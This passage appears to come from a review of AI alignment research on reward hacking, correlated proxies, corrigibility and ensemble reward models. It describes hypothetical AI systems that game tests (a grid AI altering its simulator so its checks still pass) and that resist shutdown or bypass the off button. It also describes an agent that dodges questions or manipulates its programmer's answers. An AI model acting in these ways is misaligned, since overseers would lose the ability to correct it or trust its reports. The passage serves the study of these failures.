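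Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study agents that take many actions in a row. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in training a language model on human feedback, they found proxies that correlated with the true reward under ordinary behavior. Average speed, for example, is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Optimizing these proxies broke the correlation and reduced the true reward below its starting level.

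They also prove a guarantee. If r is the correlation under ordinary behavior, the new behavior is better than the old one whenever its gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, is more than

√((1 − r²) × χ²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new behavior is from the old. It equals the coverage coefficient of the new behavior minus 1. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 4, a gain of 0.87 standard deviations is enough. If χ² is 10,000, the gain must exceed 44 standard deviations, so a proxy that is quite accurate near the old behavior guarantees very little far from it.

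Chi-squared divergence rises much more than KL divergence when rare behavior becomes more common. The model that wins a jackpot of over a million once in 100,000 answers has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a χ² of about 100 million. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing χ², measured over both the situations an agent encounters and its actions, and this worked better in their experiments. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength should equal the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A less accurate proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty, and engineers can set the penalty correctly only if they know how accurate their proxy is.

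### How many bits a safe reward function needs

The results so far concern a particular kind of error. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask instead how much people would have to tell an AI about their values to make it safe. In their model, the AI receives a reward function that scores outcomes. It then learns how its environment works and carries out the plan with the highest expected score.

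One paper calls an AI's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the results of two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, which is probably terrible. In one of the paper's examples, an AI maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, neither of which an incompetent AI could do.

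Let s be the safety threshold and b the baseline, which is roughly the value to expect when a capable AI pursues a random goal. (More exactly, it is the average plus half a standard deviation.) Let p be the attainability, which is the best chance that a capable AI has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A reward function that keeps the AI at or above the threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about people's true values:

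(1/p) × [s × log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

The bracketed term is a KL divergence. It measures the information needed to reach s when uninformed choices achieve only b. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, it is about 2.3 bits.

The factor 1/p is there because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the AI will later discover that only one group is attainable. It will bring about the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The designers don't know which group it will be, so they have to make sure a good outcome scores highest in enough groups. At 2.3 bits per group, that takes about 2.3 million bits.

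This is only about 0.3 megabytes. A choice between two answers conveys at most 1 bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, several times as many as Aouad and colleagues used but within reach of a large company. The bound becomes prohibitive only under more extreme assumptions:

| Attainability | Baseline | Bits per group | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2,300 bits |
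| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes) |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 9.0 | 9 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ bits (290,000 terabytes) |

Attainability matters most, because the bound grows in proportion to 1/p but only logarithmically as the baseline falls. Marklund and colleagues argue that both factors are enormous in practice. An outcome in their model is the entire future the AI observes, so describing one might take terabytes, and a safe reward function might have to cover millions or billions of them.

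The claim about attainability is reasonable, since no AI can bring about one exact future in every detail. The claim about terabytes is harder to accept, because the part in square brackets depends on how rare good futures are, not on how long it takes to describe one. That part would reach a terabyte only if the chance of a random future being good were one in a number with trillions of digits. Good futures may be rare but still far more common than that, since most details of a future don't affect whether it is good.

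### When less capability does better

The same model gives a more hopeful result for weaker AI, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. For any number of bits, however small, some reward function of that size improves on uninformed behavior if the AI optimizes it gently enough. The only condition is that some uninformed plans that look equally good beforehand may differ in how well they turn out.

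Suppose an AI starts by picking at random from 1,000 plans. Of these, 500 are mediocre, with a true value of 0.1 and a proxy score of 0. Another 499 are good, with a true value of 0.9 and a score of 1. The last is a disaster with a true value of −1, but the proxy mistakenly gives it a score of 3. As in the model of Marklund and colleagues, let optimization multiply each plan's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimization pressure:

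| Optimization pressure (λ) | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −0.96 |

Gentle optimization mainly moves probability from mediocre plans to good ones, and the proxy scores those plans accurately. The disastrous plan starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but its probability grows faster than any other plan's, reaching about 9 percent at a pressure of 2 and 44 percent at 3. The true value of the result therefore rises and then falls, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models. The theorem guarantees that a safe level of pressure exists, but the benefit may be very small, and designers who don't know the true values can't use the theorem to find that level. In the example, a modest increase in pressure takes the result from nearly the best to worse than random choice.

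### If values have a pattern

The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Value learning relies on these values being related. For example, telling an AI not to kill the cat also gives it evidence that it shouldn't kill the dog.

Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which outcomes form clusters and everything within a cluster has the same value. What matters then is the chance that the AI can reach some outcome in a given cluster. Suppose each cluster contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable:

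| How attainability varies within a cluster | Chance that the cluster is attainable | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| Independently for each outcome | 63% | about 4 bits |
| All outcomes are attainable together or not at all | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |

They think the second row is closer to the truth, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally easy to reach. They conclude that generalization probably won't help much. But the clusters that matter to people can be very broad. "Everyone is alive and free to object" covers very many different futures, and an AI could probably reach some of them in almost any environment. Their model also treats the values of different clusters as independent, which again rules out general principles.

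If people's values do follow general principles, a safe reward function needs no more information than a complete description of those values. If that description would fit into a million bits, a perfect reward function needs at most a million bits, however unlikely each outcome is to be attainable. This fits Yudkowsky's own suggestion that a program for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves. Language models also learn from an immense amount of human writing, much of which conveys what people care about, so they don't have to get all their information from comparisons.

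The independence assumption is still useful as a warning about strange outcomes. A learned model generalizes from whatever pattern it has found, which may be the wrong one. For example, the model trained on judgments of the robot hand generalized well from one apparent grasp to another. If human values have no clear pattern in the situations that only a very capable AI could create, or if the model has learned a different pattern, correct judgments about ordinary life provide little information about those situations.

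The proof also assumes that what people value is independent of what they can attain. But people form many of their preferences around things they can get, and they have built institutions that make some good outcomes easy to reach. This dependence should help an AI more if it stays near familiar conditions.

### If the AI can ask after it has looked

The other crucial assumption is that designers fix the reward function before the AI learns about its environment. If they don't, the factor 1/p can disappear. In the example with a million groups, an AI that first learns which group is attainable can ask people about only that group. The answer takes 2.3 bits, about a millionth of the information needed when the reward function is fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues agree that learning during deployment could greatly reduce the burden, since people could react to what the AI does, and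 the AI could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and pick up other evidence of people's wishes.

For this to work, the AI has to ask before it acts and describe the attainable outcomes in terms that people can judge. It also has to treat the answers as changing its goal. An AI that does all its learning in training and then pursues a finished reward function is back in the situation that the theorem describes, even if that reward function came entirely from human feedback. (The theorem doesn't directly cover an AI that has stopped training and isn't explicitly maximizing a reward, which Marklund and colleagues leave for future work.)

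Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion about features the proxy omits. In their model, a robot does no harm if it keeps every omitted feature unchanged, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. People can also keep improving the world by regularly giving the robot a new proxy that covers whatever currently matters most, as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to these updates. Combining the two methods eventually leads to the best possible state. Neth doubts that people could do this, because they would need to measure every feature and know how much each one matters at every moment, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

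## Whether the machine's uncertainty appears where its errors are

An AI designed to ask people when it is uncertain will neither ask nor hold back if it is confident about an outcome it has misjudged. Armstrong argued that an AI that properly accounts for its designers' uncertainty no longer has a Goodhart problem. Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least regressional Goodhart effects.

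### An average of wrong answers

Demski starts from the intuition that a weighted average of nearly right value functions is itself only nearly right. If optimizing one such function is unsafe, it isn't obvious why optimizing the average should be safe. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but this is only a difference of degree.

The Bayesian defense is that an option's true value matches its posterior mean on average. This holds if the agent's prior is right, which is a strong assumption. Theorists often make a weaker one, called realizability, that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski doubts even this, because the agent is a small part of the world it is trying to model, and the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses the agent can hold.

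Without realizability, even regressional effects can persist. Suppose true values are on average half of an agent's raw estimates, but the agent considers only two hypotheses: that true values equal the estimates, or that they are 80 percent of them. After enough disappointing results, it becomes almost certain of the second. It still expects 3.2 from an option with an estimate of 4 but gets 2 on average, and more results don't close the gap. Someone with a record of its past expectations and results could fix the problem by marking future expectations down.

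Demski therefore wants estimates to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve them by systematically moving them up or down. Some learning methods achieve this in the long run even if none of their hypotheses is true. But they correct an error only after seeing enough examples of it, so they offer little protection against extremal Goodhart, where the agent has rarely or never encountered the options that matter.

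Another defense is that the prior only has to give people's true values a reasonable weight. Demski points out that this doesn't guarantee the true values any influence on the result, because high scores under other hypotheses can outweigh a low score under the true one. Suppose each hypothesis scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the true one has a weight of 40 percent. An outcome that scores 0 by the true values and 1 by all the others averages 0.6, which beats the 0.4 average of an outcome that scores 1 by the true values and 0 by the others. Only a weight above one half guarantees the true values any influence. Demski grants that this is the worst case, since hypotheses that fit the same evidence should agree about a lot. It is harder to say whether they would still agree about the outcomes a strong optimizer picks.

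Armstrong accepted in the discussion that his argument needs realizability, but thought he could meet that requirement. In his research, a defined procedure turns observations of a person into that person's values, so the correct answer is among the hypotheses by definition, as long as the set of hypotheses is large enough. In Yudkowsky's terms, this puts the formal target T among the hypotheses but doesn't make T equal to the true values V. Armstrong added that designers needn't foresee every future problem if the AI will recognize a problem when it meets one. He also thought the threshold of one half applies only if true value rises roughly in proportion to resources, and not if people lose a great deal whenever some essential good runs short, as in his calculation with 1,005 variables.

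Demski preferred not to rely on assumptions about resources, and still expected a method that doesn't need a true hypothesis to be more robust. They agreed that extra information of Armstrong's kind can reduce Goodhart effects, but whether it can remove them remained unclear. Another participant objected that an uncertain AI would keep asking questions. Demski answered that further questions will eventually no longer be worth asking, and the AI will then optimize whatever mixture of hypotheses is left.

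### When there is nothing left to learn

The essay *updated deference* uses that stopping point to object to the idea of making an AI defer by making it uncertain. Once an AI has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. This problem is known as fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, explains it with a deliberately absurd example. An AI has three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer screams and runs for the off switch. That rules out blue paperclips and leaves two theories. Suppose that each of these gives no value to the other's product, and that people left to themselves would achieve 60 percent of what the AI thinks possible:

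| What the AI does | Value it expects |
|---|---|
| Guesses which theory is right and acts on it | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off and carry on without it | 60 |
| Stays on, finds out which theory is right, then acts | 100 |

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn what people want only by letting them decide whether to switch it off. If it can also learn in other ways, its uncertainty gives it a reason to question people, but not to obey them. For example, an AI that is unsure what color of paperclip people like could ask them, learn that it is red, and then fill the universe with red paperclips.

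An AI that expects to know enough later also has a reason to avoid being switched off now, while it is still unsure. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help either, because the AI will average over it and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

People wanted the AI to defer to them as protection in case its formal target was wrong, but a wrong target is what makes deference fail here. The AI with the brain scan had the same flaw. If the target is what people really want, an AI that insists on staying switched on to finish learning is helping them.

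A real solution would need an AI that regards its own final conclusion as untrustworthy, even after taking that suspicion into account. This is an odd belief, since a reasoner would normally use any such warning to correct its conclusion. As an analogy, *updated deference* gives a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveler that whichever of two cities they choose will be the fatal one. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent this situation, which might be a starting point for research.

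### A sign error

An AI can resist correction long before it has learned everything if its designers have made a mistake in its model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with small games based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. The human recommends an action, and the AI decides whether to follow the recommendation.

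A correctly built AI does well because it learns θ from the recommendation. But in one game out of ten, the AI has a plus sign where the minus should be, so it calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, and both beat the safe action. This AI is still uncertain about θ, but no recommendation can change its choice. Its model of people allows for occasional random mistakes, so it can attribute an objection to one. In 5 percent of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. No game pays more than 2, so people would do better on average not to play.

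Carey then tries several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|
| The AI may shut down when told to, but decides for itself | The faulty AI refuses, and the average stays negative |
| Hard-wired code makes the AI obey a shutdown order | The average rises to 0.9 |
| The same, but the AI can take a route that avoids the button | The faulty AI takes that route, and the average is negative again |
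| The AI gets a large reward for shutting down | Even the correct AI shuts itself down, so the average is 0 |
| Shutting down pays what the AI expected to earn by carrying on | This works if avoiding the button costs the AI something, and fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is worthwhile for an AI with correct beliefs about the reward. Their theorem doesn't apply to Carey's AI, because it has incorrect beliefs that more evidence won't correct.

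Milli and colleagues suggested a test for this kind of fault. The AI obeys people for a trial period, checks whether its model predicted their instructions, and if not, defers to them from then on. Carey describes an AI that would pass the test and still fail. Because it records a good action and a bad one as the same action, it predicts people's choices perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action every time afterwards. If the good action were shutting down, it would ignore every order to do so. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small piece of code that engineers can verify, so that it works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

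### Russell's reply

Russell objected that an AI should never be certain of something false. In his proposal, the AI begins with a weak prior that rules out very little and narrows it down gradually. As long as it could still learn more, it acts cautiously and asks permission. The AI in the paperclip example is certain that people want office supplies, which could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. Russell also argued that the AI can stay on to learn without asking only if doing so is sure to be harmless. If it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, people may object, and it again has a reason to let them decide.

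Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. He believes that any learning rule people can now write down would leave the AI's average estimate far from human values at that point.

Russell replied that even if the prior excludes people's exact values, it may include values that differ from them by 0.1 percent. An AI that maximized those would give people at least 99.9 percent of the best possible result, which is probably much more than they could achieve by themselves. This guarantee holds because Russell measures the difference by what happens after maximization. A model that is off by 0.1 percent on ordinary outcomes has no such guarantee, as the example based on Huang and colleagues' bound showed.

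*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* says the disagreement depends on whether the AI's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if such an error is possible, and Russell's works if it isn't. The error is hard to rule out, since a single wrong sign was enough to produce it in Carey's example. How often it would occur in a system trained on large amounts of human data is an empirical question. Researchers can run a limited test on reward models by checking whether anything in the system indicates uncertainty when the model badly overrates an answer.

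### Several reward models instead of one

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, with no indication of how far to trust it. The most common remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If the members make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one member's mistake will get ordinary scores from the others, and the disagreement is a warning.

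There are three common ways to combine the scores. One is to take the mean. Another is to take the minimum, so that an answer is only as good as its harshest judge allows. The third is to take the mean and subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. Suppose five members score two answers, and the penalty is half the variance:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
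| Mean | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 3 |

The mean favors answer A, and the other two rules favor answer B.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are cases of one formula. If r is an answer's uncertain reward and b is a positive number, its pessimistic value is

−b × log E[exp(−r/b)]

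The formula describes a contest with an imaginary opponent who can replace the expected distribution of rewards with a worse one, but has to pay b for every nat of KL divergence between the two. When b is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything, and the result is the mean. As b approaches zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the reward follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the pessimistic value is exactly

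m − s²/(2b)

With the variance penalty at b = 1, the pessimistic chooser subtracts half of an answer's variance from its mean. An answer with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 is worth 3 − 2 = 1. An answer with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5 is worth 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so the chooser prefers the second answer.

Real ensembles may not look normal, and the approximation can then go badly wrong. For answer A above, with one dissenting member out of five, the results are as follows:

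| b | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −16 |

A value of −16 makes no sense for an answer that no ensemble member scored below 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default, because small ensembles estimate anything more detailed very poorly. Small ensembles estimate even the variance poorly. The typical error in the variance is 71 percent with five members, and reducing it to 25 percent would take 33 members.

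The same mathematics has an optimistic version. If designers treat the choice as Bayesian inference, without an opponent, an uncertain answer gains s²/(2b) instead of losing that amount. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make a system cautious. The designers have to choose pessimism, and the variance has to reflect how wrong the ensemble is.

### What disagreement reveals

The first tests on language models were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then tried best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers.

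In best-of-n, the minimum and the variance penalty led to no overoptimization, but the mean led to some when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 percent higher with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

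These conditions suited ensembles, because flipping labels at random produces errors without the patterns that people's errors often have. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and got less reassuring results. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. For every task, they then made five reward models from each language model, or 25 per size.

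The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed when the researchers used them to select answers. Two reward models built on different language models gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Those built on the same language model agreed more often, including on answers that the others scored much lower. An ensemble is therefore more useful if its members have little in common. In one summarization test with the largest reward models, the selected summary beat an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble built on one language model, and 90 percent with an ensemble built on five.

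But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways of exploiting the reward that even the more varied ensemble did not prevent, because all its members rewarded the same habits. About 8 percent of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with about half of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

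Ensembles usually disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data. Far from that data, they may all extend the same pattern. Suppose five members have learned that longer answers are better, and add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for every 100 words, although quality really peaks at 200 words:

| | 200-word answer | 1,000-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.8 to 2.2 | 9 to 11 |
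| Mean | 2 | 10 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 9 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.99 | 9.75 |

Every rule picks the longer answer by a wide margin. The members disagree a little more about the longer answer, but only about how good it is.

A standard statistical calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose each of five members has an error with a variance of 1, and let the correlation between any two members' errors vary:

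| Correlation between errors | Variance visible among the scores | Actual error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

As an ensemble's members share more of their errors, the ensemble looks more confident but becomes less accurate. A variance penalty therefore weakens when a stronger one is needed.

Later work has found the same limitation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier research by Gleave and Irving, who found that the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual error. They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they came from the same language model. Using models from different developers may not be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four models from four developers.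 Training went more smoothly than with one judge but ended in the same late collapse. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for ensembles and a rate at which the average improves as members from different training runs are added. Adding members reduces the errors that vary between runs but not those that every run produces.

### Penalizing what is unfamiliar

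Another approach measures how unusual an answer is, regardless of whether the reward models agree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for best-of-n. Yu and colleagues train a small network on typical answers to predict the activity in one layer of the reward model. The network's error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they use the error as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score. This reverses a long-standing practice in reinforcement learning, where researchers use similar prediction errors to reward agents for exploring.

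They tested it on a language model with 3 billion parameters, choosing among up to 512 answers to problems with known solutions. The small network had seen only answers to grade-school mathematics problems, so the harder mathematics and the general reasoning tasks were new to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512, with the best result at any n in parentheses:

| Method of choosing | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics | General reasoning |
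|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty only | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On grade-school mathematics, the penalty prevented most of the decline, and the result with 512 answers was better than the reward model alone achieved with any number of answers. On one problem, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong, and did not follow the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

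How well the penalty works depends on what the small network is trained to predict, and how accurately. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own features, accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 75 percent. A larger network predicted more accurately but did slightly worse than a smaller one, apparently because it also predicted the strange answers well and so failed to flag them.

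The last row of the table shows that, on the two harder sets of problems, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, which reflects poorly on the reward model. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers in the expected format, which works well when typical answers are often right. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety problems, but their experiments don't test that. Their proof that it beats ordinary best-of-n covers only a simplified linear setting.

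A test for unfamiliar answers can detect an error that every member of an ensemble shares, but only if the error occurs in answers unlike the training data. If OpenAI's robot hand had often hovered in the clips people judged, hovering would have been familiar and the test would have missed it.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble of five networks, which estimate how much reward each action will lead to, with simulated disagreement among human judges. With the settings Singha used, the agent divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus the sum of the two standard deviations. An action with an estimated value of 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 1 scores about 1.3. An action with an estimated value of 2 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.1 scores about 1.7, so the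 agent prefers the second action.

In the main test, agents crossed a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 10. Three trap squares gave a reward of 4 on each visit, although visits were harmful under the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent entered the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 percent. Three established methods that limit risk or restrict how fast an agent changes did no better than the standard agent.

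Tests on a smaller grid with one trap showed which parts mattered:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 16.2 |
| Estimates both kinds of uncertainty but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts only for disagreement among judges | 9 |
| Discounts only for disagreement in the ensemble | 4 |
| Discounts for both | about 0 |

Knowing about the uncertainty helped very little until the agent acted on it.

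The experiment can't show that uncertainty appears where the errors are, because Singha designed the simulation so that it would. Singha assumes that the error in a reward is, on average, no larger than some amount that rises with uncertainty. The simulation makes this true of the traps by having one of the three judges give ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at a trap and 0.2 everywhere else, so the judges disagree most about the squares the agent should avoid. If all the judges had liked the traps, there would have been no disagreement to warn the agent. The results do show how useful a good warning signal would be, though the agent took two to three times the usual resources to train.

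### What pessimism costs

If an agent's estimates are correct posterior means, pessimism can only lower its average result. In the example from Hahami and colleagues' formula, the pessimistic agent chooses an answer with a mean of 2 over one with a mean of 3, giving up an average of 1 point each time. At any b above 1.75, it would choose the answer with a mean of 3. Pessimism is worthwhile only if the agent overrates uncertain options more than certain ones, which is the point in dispute.

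The experiments differ on how much pessimism hurts performance. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic rules matched or beat a single reward model, though they warned that taking the minimum score can reduce performance. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior overall, and the plain mean usually did as well as any other rule. Because the minimum uses only the lowest score, one model's mistakenly low score can cause a good answer to be rejected. Yu and colleagues make a similar complaint about Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n. They argue that it discounts unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, so it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

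Singha's agent seems to have lost more reward. Reaching the goal on the large grid earns 10 points, and step penalties total at most 8 per episode, so a successful episode should score at least 2. The agent averaged 1.23, which suggests that it often avoided the traps without reaching the goal.

Caution at one stage of training may even do harm at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes language models that were first trained on a fixed set of data, with varying pressure to stay close to the original model, and then trained further with reinforcement learning against an ensemble. More conservative training in the first stage made reward hacking worse in the second, although engineers usually assume it makes the second stage safer.

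Choosing how much pessimism to apply also requires knowing the right answers. On grade-school mathematics, Yu and colleagues got the best results by giving the penalty about 80 percent of the weight, but on the harder problems, dropping the reward model altogether worked better. They could tell because every problem had a known solution. For tasks where nobody can check the answer, designers would have to guess the weight. As with quantilizers, the most useful answers may also be among the unfamiliar ones.

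## Whether continued human feedback repairs the errors

An error can be obvious to anyone watching even when the system's own uncertainty doesn't reveal it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that their robot hand was only hovering and changed the camera picture. Supporters of continued learning want people to be able to correct an AI in this way for as long as it operates. People then wouldn't have to supply in advance all the information a finished reward function may need. The AI could also ask about anything it is unsure of, and it would have a reason to wait for the answer, as in the off-switch game.

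Correcting an AI and answering its questions take time, and people can only object to what they notice. But an AI can also learn from what people have already done to their surroundings.

### Reading preferences from a room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot sees that the vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she doesn't want it broken.

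The method considers every past that could have led to the present state of the room, s₀:

P(s₀ | reward) = sum of P(past | reward) over all pasts that end in s₀

It then picks the reward function that makes the present state most probable. Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on half of all trips across the room, while someone who cares never would. Each trip the vase survives doubles the odds that Alice cares, so after ten trips they are about 1,000 times higher than at the start.

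The robot adds this inferred reward to its instructions. In small simulated worlds, Shah and colleagues compared this robot with one that followed its instructions literally, and with two simpler safeguards. One penalizes any change to the scene, and the other penalizes actions that make some states unreachable.

| Situation | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
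|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fragile toy train moving around a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, which the instructions don't mention | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

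The robot that penalized change broke the moving train at once, because that kept the train in the same place. The robot that inferred preferences broke the distant vase. Alice had never had a reason to walk near the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When this second robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and it left the vase alone.

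These robots already had a model of how their worlds worked, and the researchers had chosen which features the robots used. The method also misses anything people value but did not bring about. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but it is there in spite of what they do.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as one of many kinds of human choice that reveal preferences, and each kind needs its own interpretation. People tend to praise a robot for doing better than they expected, so a robot that treats praise as a score will misjudge what they want.

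As evidence, the state of the room has an advantage over praise and answers because the robot can't have influenced it. Alice left the room that way before anyone switched the robot on.

### An agent that gains by not asking

An AI that acts while it is still learning its goal can often predict how a human's answer to a question would change that goal. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that the AI may then have a reason to avoid the question or influence the answer.

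His example, based on a comedy sketch, is an agent that is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths and gives each a probability of 50 percent. Its programmer could settle the matter with one word. Suppose the agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because under its divided values they are worth 1.5 and the cake only 0.5. Whether it asks depends on the answer it expects:

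| What it can produce | Answer it expects | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cake or three deaths | Either, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| One cake or three deaths | "Cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Three cakes or one death | "Cake" | 3 | 1.5 |

In the second case, the agent knows its programmer would say "cake", so it doesn't ask. In the third, it would give up to 1.5 to hear the same word. A more capable agent could choose whom to ask, wait until that person was tired, or phrase the question to get the answer it wanted. In extreme cases, it could use bribes or threats, or take over the channel and send itself the answer.

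Ordinary evidence doesn't create this incentive. Someone certain that a medical test will come back positive should already believe what a positive result would show. Armstrong therefore requires that no action by the agent can change its expected belief about which values are correct. Under this requirement, an agent that knew the answer would be "cake" would already value cake.

The requirement has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and someone is about to tell it that the right choice is the harder one. Its average belief would stay at 50 percent, but its expected value would fall from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not be told.

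Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that met this requirement. He proposed another design, which adjusts the agent's score whenever its values change so that it neither gains nor loses from the change. This agent has no reason to resist correction or to seek it. But it would sacrifice anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

### Learning that the agent cannot rig

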